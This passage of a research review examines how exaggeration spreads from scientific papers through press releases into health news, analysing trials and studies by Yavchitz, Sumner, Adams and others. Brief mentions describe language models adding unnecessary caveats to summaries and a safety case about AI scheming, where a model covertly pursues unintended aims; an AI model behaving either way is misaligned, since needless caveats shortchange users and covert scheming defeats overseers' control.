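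RIGOURATE also takes a paper's results at face value, so a modest claim based on a badly flawed experiment can get a good score. A fair claim can get a bad score if the search misses the relevant passage. The scoring instructions also cover missing limitations and a lack of experimental detail, which are faults in a paper but not necessarily exaggerations in the claim.

### Whether any of the samples isolates alignment papers

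None of these studies gives separate results for safety papers. James and colleagues did not report scores by topic, and Oh's leaderboards mostly measure how capable models are. Qiu and colleagues combined safety papers with those on fairness, privacy and interpretability in one group of 589.

The nearest thing to an alignment-only sample is a pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, for which Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers alone. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to make the system fail) of its central claim. Navaie did not score overstatement, and a paper can list its limitations and still exaggerate in the abstract. Navaie also counts mechanistic interpretability as a branch of alignment research. By that definition, some of the papers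 Joshi and colleagues coded are alignment papers, although the team did not select them as such.

One documented mismatch within an alignment paper is in a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. This one concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the abstract uses the words "almost certainly incapable", while a diagram of the argument states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood the diagram's broader claim to be deliberate, since it rested on an assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm in any case. RIGOURATE would probably miss this mismatch, because it takes claims only from the abstract and introduction and treats figures as evidence.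 It might count the diagram as support for the abstract.

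## Where does exaggeration in the news begin?

In medical news, exaggeration has usually appeared before the journalist started writing. In each of three studies that compared papers, press releases and news stories, roughly 70% to 90% of the stories with spin or exaggerated causal claims followed a press release with the same fault. These figures don't show whether press officers or scientists were responsible, and the stage at which exaggeration seemed to begin varied with what each study compared.

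### Spin in 41 trials

Yavchitz and colleagues studied 70 press releases about randomised trials from EurekAlert!, an online database of science press releases. They looked for spin in each abstract's conclusions and in the press release. For the 41 trials that reached the news, they also checked the story with the most words about the trial.

Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to a press release and a news story with the same spin. Of the 24 abstracts without spin, three led to press releases that added some, and the news repeated it each time. The paper's totals make it possible to work out the remaining cases:

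| Abstract | Press release | News story | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spin | Spin | Spin | 16 |
| Spin | No spin | Spin | 1 |
| No spin | Spin | Spin | 3 |
| No spin | No spin | Spin | 1 |
| No spin | No spin | No spin | 20 |

Two percentages in the paper do not match these counts. It reports spin in 5% of news stories when the abstract had none and in 13% when the press release had none, but the counts give 4 of 24 (17%) and 2 of 22 (9%). Sumner and colleagues, who cite the study, also report four spun stories after an abstract without spin. The 5% may be 1 of 21, the rate when neither the abstract nor the release had spin, and the 13% may be 3 of 24, the rate at which releases added spin when the abstract had none. Whatever the explanation, only one of the 21 spun stories had no spin in the abstract or the release.

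Among the 70 trials, press releases had spin in 26 of the 28 cases (93%) where the abstract did and 7 of the 42 (17%) where it did not, a risk ratio of 5.6 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.0). Spin was also more common in releases about small trials and trials in specialist journals, but neither factor stayed in the final statistical model once it included spin in the abstract. Press officers had written 40 of the releases, and 48% of those had spin, compared with 47% of the rest, a smaller difference than one would expect if press officers were the main source.

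The team's other measure, readers' impressions of the treatment, also shows no sign that the news added exaggeration. Assessors overestimated the treatment's benefit based on 19 of the 70 press releases (27%) and 10 of the 41 news stories (24%).

Yavchitz and colleagues wrote that spin in press releases and news was "probably related" to spin in the abstract. *Scientists "Spin" Results*, a news story about their study in The Scientist, went further and put most of the blame on "the researchers themselves".

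### Exaggeration in university press releases

Sumner and colleagues took the paper's own claims as the baseline and checked whether the press release or the news went further. In a 2019 replication, Bratton and colleagues applied nearly the same method to 348 press releases from the same 20 universities. The table gives the results of both studies. "Human inference" means presenting research on animals, cells or simulations as if it were about people.

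| Exaggeration | Releases from | Press releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | Stories that exaggerated after other releases | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claims | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6–51) |
| Causal claims | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 (9.0–62.2) |
| Human inference | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15–211) |
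| Human inference | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 (6.1–116) |
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5–12) |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 (0.3–1.5) |

The odds ratios measure how closely exaggeration in the news went with exaggeration in the release, but not how much of the exaggerated news followed such releases. For that, one also needs the number of stories in each group. In 2011, 92 stories followed a release with an exaggerated causal claim and 169 followed another release:

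- 81% of 92 is about 75 exaggerated stories.
- 18% of 169 is about 30 exaggerated stories.

About 75 of the 105 stories with exaggerated causal claims, or 71%, followed an exaggerated release. This estimate is rough because Sumner and colleagues adjusted their percentages to account for several stories coming from one release. The same calculation gives about 76% for exaggerated advice and 86% for exaggerated inferences to humans. In the other 29% of stories with exaggerated causal claims, the journalist went beyond both the paper and the university's release, though some of these studies may have had a second release from the journal.

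Sumner and colleagues assigned most of the responsibility for exaggeration to scientists, because scientists usually draft university press releases with press officers and approve them before they go out. The team did not want to shift the blame from journalists to press officers.

The results for causal claims were almost identical in the replication. Human inference in the news also remained strongly associated with human inference in press releases, but it became less common in the releases, falling from 36% to 21%. Bratton and colleagues suggest that this fall may reflect greater openness about animal research more than a decline in hype. Some researchers and press officers had told them that they left animals out of press releases to avoid revealing where animal research took place. In 2014 most of the universities signed an agreement to be open about such research, including in their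 releases. The timing fits, but the study cannot show that the agreement caused the fall.

In the replication, the association for advice disappeared. Stories were slightly more likely to contain extra advice when the press release had not added any, though that difference could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the change between the two studies, because their confidence intervals do not overlap. Part of the change may come from the coding, since the replication dropped the category of implicit advice. Another possible explanation is that the measure of advice was flawed, as the team suspected. If journalists often add sensible advice of their own, there is no reason to expect it to depend on the advice in the press release.

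*Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"; Schat, Bossema and colleagues, 2018) repeated the original study in the Netherlands with 129 press releases and 185 news stories. The causal claim was exaggerated in 34 of 37 stories (92%) when the press release had exaggerated it, and in 6 of 105 (6%) when the release had not. Of the 40 exaggerated stories, 34 (85%) followed an exaggerated release.

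The Dutch team expressed the association as a relative risk of 16 (92% divided by 6%, before rounding), which can't be compared directly with the British odds ratio of 20 because the two are different measures. The British relative risk for causal claims is about 4.5, and the Dutch odds ratio would be about 187. Neither Dutch figure is precise, since the 37 stories came from only 15 press releases.

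In one of the Dutch cases, a paper reported that people in creative occupations were less likely to have Parkinson's disease. The press release and the news stories claimed that creative work protects against the disease, but the paper had reported a correlation. The disease or its early effects could also steer people away from creative work. When a fact-checker from the newspaper *de Volkskrant* called, one of the researchers said that the news had misrepresented her results, although the press release had made the same claim first.

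### What journalists add

Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, attribute a larger share of the exaggeration to journalism. They started with the health stories people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, sampling 64 stories about 50 papers. Twenty-one reviewers trained in causal inference judged how well each study could support a causal claim, and then how strongly causal the wording was in the paper and in the story.

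The story used stronger causal language than the paper in 35 of the 64 cases (55%), equally strong language in 25 (39%) and weaker language in four (6%). Reviewers considered the language too strong in 34% of the papers as well as 48% of the stories. They also found that 58% of the stories misreported the study's question, results, intervention or population.

The paper gives two different baselines for the 48% figure. According to its abstract, reviewers compared the stories' language with the strength of the evidence, but according to its results section, they compared it with the language of the academic paper. As a check, the team compared the separate ratings of language and evidence and found that 42% of papers and 67% of stories used language too strong for the evidence.

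Haber and colleagues did not code press releases, so some of what journalists appear to have added may have come from press offices. Their sample also reflects what readers choose to share. If 40 of 100 stories exaggerate and people share each of those twice as often as the others, sharing alone raises the proportion of exaggerated stories from 40% to 57%. The team warned against treating the results as evidence that journalists or scientists systematically exaggerate.

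Journalists could also remove exaggeration, for instance by asking an outside expert. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) tested this by combining the British stories from 2011 with the Dutch ones from 2015. Only about 7% of the stories quoted an outside expert who had not been supplied by the press release. Six of 46 such stories (13%) exaggerated the causal claim, compared with 172 of 612 others (28%). The odds of exaggeration were 2.6 times as high without an outside expert (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.3).

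The evidence that experts help is weak. At the 28% rate, about 13 of the 46 stories would be exaggerated, so the result depends on about seven stories. The analysis also treated stories from the same release as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Journalists who call an outside expert may be more careful anyway, or may drop a story if the expert is scathing.

New quotes of any kind made no detectable difference to how often stories contained exaggeration. About half the stories had at least one new quote, often from the scientists who did the study, and 28% of those stories contained exaggeration, compared with 26% of the rest. Speaking to the scientists evidently did little to correct claims, perhaps because they had already approved them in the press release. Bossema and colleagues found a few new quotes that explained the difference between correlation and cause, but most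 summarised the findings, stressed their importance or called for more research.

### Findings from abstracts and from limitations sections

A much larger, automated comparison seems to contradict the British and Dutch results. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) compared individual sentences instead of each document's main claim. One language model picked out sentences that stated results or conclusions. Another scored how closely the information in a news sentence matched that in a sentence from the paper, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (completely the same). The team kept the pairs that scored above 3, a total of 1.1 million from 26,784 stories and 12,147 papers. It then used two more models to compare how strong the causal claims were and how certain they sounded.

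Journalists tended to weaken findings from abstracts and to overstate findings from limitations sections, where authors discuss the study's possible flaws. If journalists did weaken findings from abstracts, it is odd that 39% of the British stories in 2011 made stronger causal claims than the paper they covered.

Much of the conflict probably comes from which sentences the two teams compared. Take an invented paper on yoga:

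| Where | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Abstract | "Yoga reduces back pain" |
| Limitations section | "Yoga might reduce back pain, but people in less pain may be more willing to try it" |
| News story | "Yoga can reduce back pain" |

A news sentence can be weaker than a paper's abstract but stronger than its limitations section. Wright and colleagues would count it twice, as softening compared with the abstract and as exaggeration compared with the limitations section. Sumner and colleagues would compare it only with the strongest claim in the abstract or discussion and find no exaggeration. Authors presumably put their boldest wording in the abstract and their most cautious in the limitations section, so some of this pattern would appear even if journalists always wrote with the same moderate confidence. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may write differently in different parts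 of a paper.

The two methods also give different weight to the opening of a story. Sumner and colleagues coded only the title and first two sentences. Wright and colleagues included any sentence that matched one in the paper, so ten careful sentences further down could outweigh an exaggerated opening. The automated method also makes mistakes. For news, its matching scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79, and the model that judged exaggeration was trained on 4,500 labelled findings and only 200 labelled pairs.

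The result on limitations sections suggests that journalists sometimes report a tentative finding without the doubts stated in the paper, though it does not show what share of stories mislead. Studies that look only at abstracts would miss this omission.

The same team found that press releases and science magazines matched papers more closely than general news did. This is only weak evidence that most exaggeration happens after the press release, because the matching model was trained on ratings from people who were told to give a 5 even to sentences that differed in certainty or strength. The comparison also covers individual tweets but may leave out threads, which alignment researchers commonly use to announce their work.

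### Why the studies point to different stages

A study can locate exaggeration only in the documents it codes, and only after its baseline document.

| Study | Baseline | Documents checked against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yavchitz and colleagues | Trial results | Abstract conclusions, press release, news |
| Sumner and colleagues, the replication, and Schat and colleagues | Scientific paper | Press release, news |
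| Haber and colleagues | Strength of the evidence, and the paper's wording | Paper, news |
| Wright and colleagues | Single sentences from the paper | News |

Yavchitz and colleagues could detect spin in the abstract and found most of it there. The British and Dutch teams used the paper as their baseline, so they could not detect exaggeration within it. Their finding that exaggeration often first appears in the press release can be true even if the papers contain a lot of overstatement. Haber and colleagues had no press releases to compare, so anything a press office added would look like the journalist's work.

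The studies also cover different kinds of research. Yavchitz and colleagues looked only at randomised trials, where spin often means playing down a failed main test. The British causal claims came from observational studies, where the usual fault is a verb that is too strong. A journalist can easily change "is associated with" to "increases" without reading the paper, but to promote a favourable subgroup, they must first know that there was one, and they would normally have to learn that from the abstract or the press release.

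No one has counted how often exaggeration begins at each of these steps for alignment results. The abstract by Betley and colleagues left out the 20% rate, which fits the pattern in the 41 trials. But this is a single case, and the paper's early coverage involved no press release.

### Why association does not prove that press releases cause exaggerated news

All of these studies are observational, so they cannot establish cause, like the correlational health studies whose coverage they criticise. Leiden University's account of the Dutch study, *exaggeration in medical news starts with the press release* (2018), goes further than the paper, in which Schat and colleagues state that their results are correlational and that journalists may have worked from the paper or another news story without consulting the release.

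Press officers and journalists may exaggerate independently if a paper's wording tempts both in the same way. The coding alone can also produce an association between exaggeration in press releases and in the news. Both can exaggerate a cautious paper, but neither can exaggerate a paper whose claim is already at the top of the causal scale, such as "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

Imagine 100 papers, each with one press release and one news story. Forty of the papers are already at the top of the scale, and press officers exaggerate 33 of the remaining 60. Journalists never see the releases, and exaggerate 81% of those 60 papers regardless:

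- After the 33 exaggerated releases, 81% of stories exaggerate.
- After the other 67 releases, journalists can exaggerate only the 27 cautious papers. They do so in about 22 cases, or 33%.

The odds ratio in this example is about 9, even though the press releases had no influence. In the real data from 2011 the second figure was 18%, not 33%, so this effect alone would explain the British result only if about 52 of the 100 papers were at the top of the scale. That is probably too many, because it would mean that more than half of these correlational papers stated outright that one thing causes another. But the example shows that an odds ratio of 20 could greatly overstate the influence of press releases.

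The link between spin in abstracts and spin in press releases has similar problems. Of the 70 releases that Yavchitz and colleagues studied, 52 quoted an author of the research being publicized, and an enthusiastic author could put the same spin into both documents. Yavchitz and colleagues also do not say that the people coding spin in the releases were unaware of what the abstracts said. A coder who had just found spin in an abstract may have been quicker to see it in the release.

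Still, press releases very likely have some influence. About 64% of the British stories and 35% of the Dutch ones copied a quote from the release, which shows that many journalists had read it. Schat and colleagues also noticed while coding that stories often reproduced the release's text exactly, including the exaggeration. Journalists who copied the quotes are unlikely to have arrived at the same overstated claim independently.

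Even if the whole association were causal, accurate press releases would not prevent all of the exaggeration that follows exaggerated ones, because 18% of stories based on accurate releases still exaggerated causal claims. Applying that rate to the 92 stories that followed exaggerated releases in 2011 would leave about 17 exaggerated stories instead of 75. The total would fall from about 105 to 47, a reduction of 55%, rather than the 71% that would result from preventing all 75. Testing this requires changing press releases and tracking the news that follows, as researchers did in the randomised trial reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019).

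## Do more careful press releases change the news or lose coverage?

Careful press releases probably make the news somewhat more careful, and there is little sign that they lose much coverage. A randomised trial tested both questions, but its results are hard to interpret because many of the press offices were already writing cautiously.

### How the trial worked

In the trial that *Claims of causality in health news* reports, the participants were press releases, not patients. Nine UK press offices at universities, journals and funders sent in health-related releases just before issuing them. The researchers used random numbers to assign each release to one of four groups, then sent back suggested changes. They analysed 312 releases:

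| Group | Suggested change | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Replace an irrelevant word, such as "beverage" with "drink" | 89 |
| Matched claim | Make the headline and main claims fit the study design | 64 |
| Causality statement | Say whether the study can show cause and effect | 79 |
| Both | Both of the changes above | 80 |

A claim is matched when its strength fits the study design. For observational studies, the team would change "drinking wine increases cancer risk" to "drinking wine may increase cancer risk". For experiments, it recommended "increases" or "can increase", so matching could also strengthen an overly cautious claim. But 73% of the releases were about observational studies, for which matching meant more caution.

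The choice of "may" was a compromise. Petroc Sumner, who co-led the trial, says in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2022) that his team stopped recommending "is associated with" because it makes a clumsy headline, and readers treat it much like "may".

Press officers could accept, edit or refuse each suggestion. The researchers then searched major news outlets for stories about each study, up to 28 days after the release, and found 2,257. Two people coded every story without knowing the release's group or final wording.

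The suggestions changed fewer releases than the group sizes imply. *Claims of causality in health news* reports that the team set out to match the claims in 144 releases, but 55 already had matched claims and 30 made no causal claim. The team suggested changes to the other 59, and press offices adopted them in 35, about a quarter of the 144. Press offices adopted 66 of 111 suggested causality statements but only nine of 22 suggested headline changes.

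### Two ways to analyse the same trial

An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as the researchers randomised them, so a release stays in the matched-claim group even if its press officer refused every change. Because the assignment was random, a difference in the news between the groups is good evidence that the suggestions had an effect.

An as-treated analysis groups releases by their final wording. A control release that already said "may" about an observational study counts as matched, and a release whose press officer refused the change counts as unmatched. This reflects what journalists read, but the comparison is no longer randomized. For instance, careful press officers may work with careful scientists, and those scientists may also correct journalists who call.

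| Share of news stories with | Intention-to-treat: change suggested vs not | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | As-treated: release had it vs did not | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A matched headline | 56% vs 52% | 1.2 to 1.9 | 60% vs 32% | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| A matched main claim | 62% vs 60% | 0.7 to 1.6 | 67% vs 39% | 1.4 to 5.7 |
| A causality statement | 15% vs 10% | 0.9 to 2.6 | 20% vs under 1% | 16 to 156 |

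The differences between the randomised groups are small partly because the groups ended up with similar releases. Press officers often wrote cautiously without prompting. Over 30% of the drafts about observational studies already had an explicit caveat about causality, up from under 10% of releases from the same offices in 2014 and 2015. The team suggests that press officers may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching, or that the offices that volunteered were already changing their practice.

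One can estimate how much this mixing should have shrunk the results. Suppose the as-treated differences are entirely causal. Multiplying each one by the difference between the groups' final releases gives the difference that the randomised comparison should have found:

| Feature | Final releases with it: change suggested vs not | As-treated difference in news | Expected randomised difference | Observed randomised difference |
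| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched headline | 76% vs 70% | 28 points | 1.7 points | 4 points |
| Matched main claim | 91% vs 82% | 28 points | 2.5 points | 2 points |
| Causality statement | 40% vs 17% | About 20 points | About 4.5 points | 5 points |

The estimates are rough, partly because the release figures for headlines and main claims cover only observational studies. Still, the small differences between the randomised groups are about what a large effect of wording would produce. They are also compatible with no effect on main claims or causality statements, since both intervals include 1. A trial would need roughly 6,000 independent stories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference. This one had 2,257 in total, many of them about the same release.

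The result for news headlines is the only statistically significant one in the randomised comparison, but it is not very convincing. News headlines matched the evidence in 62% of cases in the group that received both suggestions, 49% in the matched-claim group and 52% in the control group. It is hard to see why matching claims would help only when combined with a causality statement, and press offices changed just nine of their own headlines because of the trial.

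The reported interval of 1.2 to 1.9 also doesn't fit the reported percentages. Figures of 56% and 52% give an odds ratio of about 1.17, just below the interval. Comparing the group that received both suggestions with the one that received only the causality statement gives an odds ratio of 1.5, near the middle of the interval, so the interval may describe that narrower comparison.

The as-treated result for causality statements is the strongest evidence that wording carries over from press releases to news. Almost none of the stories based on releases without such a statement included one. If careful journalists were adding these statements on their own, some of those stories would have had one, so the obvious explanation is that journalists copied them from the releases.

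Four in five stories still left the statement out. Utrecht University's *How universities themselves contribute to the spread of misinformation* describes a similar omission in news about ocean plastic, which the doctoral researcher Aike Vonk studied. A press release about a mealworm that could eat plastic said that much more research was needed before the mealworm could help clean up the oceans. The news stories dropped that warning and gave the impression that someone had found a solution.

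There is some reason to doubt that more careful press releases change the news. In *Examining exaggerated claims in science communication*, Bratton (2018) asked journalism students to write a story from one of several press releases that were identical except for the wording being tested. The wording made no difference to what they wrote. Bratton suspects that the students treated the task as coursework, so the result may not apply to journalists on a deadline. But the experiment did avoid the mixing that weakened the trial.

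News coverage of the trial was less cautious. Singal (2019), in *Psychologists show it's possible to fix misleading press releases*, reported that corrected releases "led to more accurate news". The randomised comparison supports this causal claim only for headlines, and only weakly. The trial's main limitation, according to its discussion section, is its reliance on the as-treated analysis.

### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

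Press officers have a reason to exaggerate if it gets their research into the news. Researchers usually measure coverage by uptake, meaning whether a release leads to any news story. Sumner and colleagues reported uptake for the releases from 2011, the 2019 replication for those from 2014 and 2015, and Schat and colleagues for Dutch releases from 2015.

| Releases | Type of exaggeration | Uptake if exaggerated | Uptake if not | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
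| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, 2011 | Causal claims | 57% | 50% | 7 (−9 to 22) |
| UK, 2011 | Advice | 59% | 52% | 7 (−6 to 21) |
| UK, 2011 | Human inference | 50% | 43% | 7 (−13 to 27) |
| UK, 2014–15 | Causal claims | 57% | 56% | 1 (−19 to 21) |
| UK, 2014–15 | Advice | 57% | 45% | 12 (−12 to 36) |
| UK, 2014–15 | Human inference | 44% | 35% | 9 (−12 to 30) |
| Netherlands, 2015 | Causal claims | 71% | 49% | 22 (0 to 44) |

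None of the British differences is statistically significant, but all six favour the exaggerated releases. If exaggeration made no difference, six independent comparisons would all point the same way only about once in 32 tries. These six are not independent, because one release can exaggerate in several ways, so their agreement is only weak evidence that exaggeration helps. The intervals are wide enough to include a benefit that would matter to a press officer.

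Schat and colleagues found that exaggerated press releases were more likely to make the news than others (relative risk 1.45, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04). Of the 21 exaggerated releases, 15 made the news, compared with 42 of the 85 others. This result is fragile, because the interval would have included 1 if one fewer exaggerated release had been reported. Schat and colleagues call the difference small and do not claim that exaggeration caused it.

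The Dutch and British results may not conflict, because their intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference, though the replication team wondered whether the countries differ or whether news practice had changed since 2011. Pooling the three comparisons for causal claims, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives exaggerated releases an advantage in news coverage of about 9 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 19).

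The trial suggests a smaller advantage for exaggeration. In its as-treated analysis, 60% of releases whose claims matched the study design made the news, compared with 58% of the rest. (The abstract reverses these figures, but the reported odds ratio fits the order given here.) Pooling these results with those of the other studies cuts the advantage of exaggeration to about 3 percentage points (−4 to 11). This estimate is rough because the trial judged claims against the study design, while the other studies judged them against the paper.

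In the randomised comparison, uptake was 55% whether or not the team had suggested matched claims, but the interval for the odds ratio (0.7 to 1.3) is also consistent with a fall from 55% to 46%. The suggestions changed only about a quarter of the releases. If cautious wording cut a release's chance of coverage by 20 percentage points, the groups would have differed by only about 5 points, which the trial could easily have missed.

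Releases with causality statements got more coverage in the as-treated analysis, 66% compared with 52%. The releases with these caveats probably differed in some other way, such as coming from press offices that get more coverage anyway. If the caveats themselves attracted journalists, the groups for which the team suggested statements should have had about 3 points more uptake than the others. They had 3 points less (53% compared with 56%), and the interval for the odds ratio (0.8 to 1.03) rules out a gain that large. Such differences between releases could also have inflated the as-treated results for headlines and main claims.

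The trial's main measure of uptake also doesn't show how much coverage a release gets. It records only whether there was any story, so a release that got three stories instead of 30 would show no loss. The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Randomised controlled trial of optimal press release wording on health-related news coverage* (2015), had defined uptake as the number and length of news stories. The researchers later moved the number of stories to a supplement because outlets often copy one another.

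Other evidence also suggests that wording matters less than press officers fear. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, extended the 2014 study to releases from science and medical journals, with broadly similar results. When trainee journalists chose which releases were newsworthy, neither the strength of the causal claim nor a caveat made a detectable difference to their choices. They mostly said they chose stories for the topic's appeal and the size of the audience.

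Maike Winters, a researcher at the Karolinska Institute, takes a slightly different view in another interview in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2022). She says that caveats do not reduce coverage but that a sensationalist framing "will have an advantage". The data are compatible with both, since a release can have a bold headline and still state the study's limits further down.

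Nobody has measured uptake for alignment results. The nearest evidence is a correlation Qiu and colleagues found between bolder machine-learning abstracts and media mentions.

### Press releases before and after the 2014 study

The study of exaggeration in British press releases received a lot of attention from press officers when it came out in December 2014. Bratton and colleagues checked whether releases changed afterwards. They compared releases from January to June 2014 with those from the same months of 2015, issued by the *BMJ*, which had published the study, and by the universities it covered. They excluded papers that already made causal claims, which left 98 releases and 322 news stories. The team removed the years from the texts so that the coders would not know which period they were reading.

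Overstated causal claims fell from 28% of releases in 2014 (95% confidence interval 16% to 45%) to 13% in 2015 (6% to 25%). The odds of such a claim were 2.7 times as high in 2014, but the difference was barely statistically significant (confidence interval 1.03 to 6.97). The sample was small, so the fall amounts to roughly seven releases.

There was also no comparison group of press offices that had not heard about the study. Staff may have changed, and other people were criticising health news at the time. A similar analysis had put the rate at 19% in 2011, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. Sumner said in his 2022 interview that his team still did not know whether its paper had caused the fall.

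In the news, overstatement fell from 30% to 20%, which was not significant. Bratton and colleagues argue that one should expect a smaller fall in the news, because journalists do not always follow the release. About 70% of stories overstate the claim when the release does, and about 15% do so when it does not. The expected share of overstated stories is therefore:

- **2014:** 0.7 × 28 + 0.15 × 72 = 30.4%
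- **2015:** 0.7 × 13 + 0.15 × 87 = 22.2%

The expected fall is about 8 points, which 322 stories could easily fail to detect.

The calculation explains why the fall in the news was not significant, but its close fit is not evidence that releases influence journalists. The 70% and 15% come from the same stories as the totals, so the calculated totals would roughly match whatever the cause, as long as neither rate changed between the two years.

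A better test is whether the share of stories overstated after careful releases changed from 15%. If journalists exaggerated independently of the releases, about 30% of stories would still have been overstated in 2015. Because fewer releases were overstated that year, the rate after careful releases would have had to rise to about 24%. Bratton and colleagues found no difference between the years in how closely news followed releases, but their interval (an odds ratio of 0.2 to 6.2) is too wide to rule out such a rise.

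A larger sample of press releases suggests that exaggeration fell gradually rather than halving suddenly after one paper. *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used software to compare the claims in releases about observational studies with those in the papers. It found exaggerated causal claims in 22% of releases, with universities exaggerating about 1.5 times as often as journals. The rate had fallen slightly over ten years, for reasons the study could not identify.

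### Reforms since the trial

No one appears to have repeated the trial since 2019. A US National Science Foundation grant that began in July 2020 funded work on PreCheck, a planned public tool for measuring exaggeration in press releases. The project was also meant to share its findings with press officers.

The main reform in Britain, a voluntary labelling system for press releases, predates the trial's publication. The Science Media Centre, which helps journalists cover science, developed it after a recommendation from the Academy of Medical Sciences, according to Times Higher Education's *Labelling system for press releases aims to reduce exaggeration* (June 2018). Under the centre's current guidance, *AMS press release labelling system for new medical research* (2024), press officers label each release to show whether the research is peer-reviewed, what type of study it is and, where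 relevant, which organism the researchers studied. The *BMJ* and the journal publisher Cell Press have adopted the system, according to Scimex's *hype or hope*.

The available evidence on the labels is a survey of 29 press officers who used them. Lethbridge, in *the labelling system for medical research press releases*, reports that most saw little or no difference in their work or their releases. About 17% said the labels had changed or might have changed their language, and about 34% said the same about how likely they were to include caveats. One press officer described checking the label when a draft headline said "causes" and softening the verb if the study was observational.

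These are press officers' impressions of their own work, collected by the organisation that runs the scheme. The survey did not compare releases with and without labels, or the news that followed them. Labels might also work better in offices that exaggerate more, since one respondent said their releases had always been "deliberately very sober".

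## Does spin mislead readers, and do language models repeat it?

Spin makes readers think better of a treatment. The effect is small among clinicians and somewhat larger among patients reading the news. It is much less clear whether spin changes what readers do. Language models tend to repeat spin in their summaries and often broaden claims further, although some recent models add unnecessary caveats.

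### Clinicians reading abstracts

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) describes the SPIIN trial, the main evidence on whether spin misleads clinicians. The researchers chose published abstracts of cancer trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome and a spun conclusion, and rewrote each one without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original or a rewritten abstract. The clinicians were experienced at reading research, and included authors and investigators of trials.

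Clinicians who read a spun abstract rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). This difference is statistically significant but may be too small to matter. The same clinicians were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so some of them had presumably noticed that something was wrong.

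*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of the pairs, about a treatment for advanced breast cancer. The original abstract calls treatment A "at least as effective as" the comparator, while the rewritten one concludes that it "was not more effective". The rewriting also removed the median length of response among patients whose cancer responded (19.0 months against 10.8), which favoured treatment A, and added the death rates, which did not. Selective reporting is a form of spin, so it makes sense to correct it too, but this means the trial can't show the effect of milder wording alone.

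### Patients reading the news

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, ran a similar test with patients and carers from a large online community. They picked 30 widely shared news stories with spin, ten for each of three types of study, and rewrote them without the spin. In each trial, 150 people read a story with spin and 150 read one without. Participants then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

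| Study in the news story | Mean rating with spin | Mean rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0–2.3) |
| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0–2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4–3.2) |

These differences are two to three times as large as the difference among clinicians. Boutron and colleagues suggest that clinicians are better at interpreting research, and that abstracts contain less spin and more data than news stories do. The trзal design probably also contributed to the gap. When several stories covered the same study, the researchers chose the one with the most spin. They also added caveats to every rewritten story, so the trials measured the combined effect of removing spin and adding caveats.

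The standard caution in stories about animal and laboratory studies was that under 1% of drugs tested that way are approved for patients. Readers of the careful versions of those stories still gave the treatments an average of 5.8 out of 10, so some of the optimism evidently doesn't depend on spin.

The readers were also an unusual group. The team invited 80,763 people to get 900 responses, and more than 80% of participants were women. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two versions, since the researchers randomly assigned which one each reader saw, but other readers might react more or less strongly.

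### From ratings to behaviour

Participants gave their ratings just after reading a story about a drug with a made-up name, which is quite different from making a decision about treatment. Most had no particular connection with the disease in their story, and Boutron and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether anyone would act differently. An effect on behaviour is plausible, though, because more than half of participants said they relied on health news when making decisions about their health.

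Coverage or early findings seem to have changed behaviour in some cases. Boutron and colleagues cite patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, who quickly began taking lithium after an animal and early-phase study, though later research found that it did not work. They also cite an analysis of UK medical records that linked critical articles about statins to more patients stopping the drugs, an interpretation that others have questioned. Neither case separates the effect of spin from that of the news itself, since desperate patients might also have tried lithium after an accurate report.

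Few studies have examined whether spin misleads readers. Of the 35 reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, only two looked at spin's effect on readers, and the reviewers counted only one of the two as evidence about decisions. That study compared articles on antidepressants for anxiety with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had judged the three trials with spun articles to be questionable or negative. It therefore took a less favourable view of those trials than the articles encouraged, but the study doesn't show that the articles changed any doctor's prescribing.

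### Which causal phrases readers tell apart

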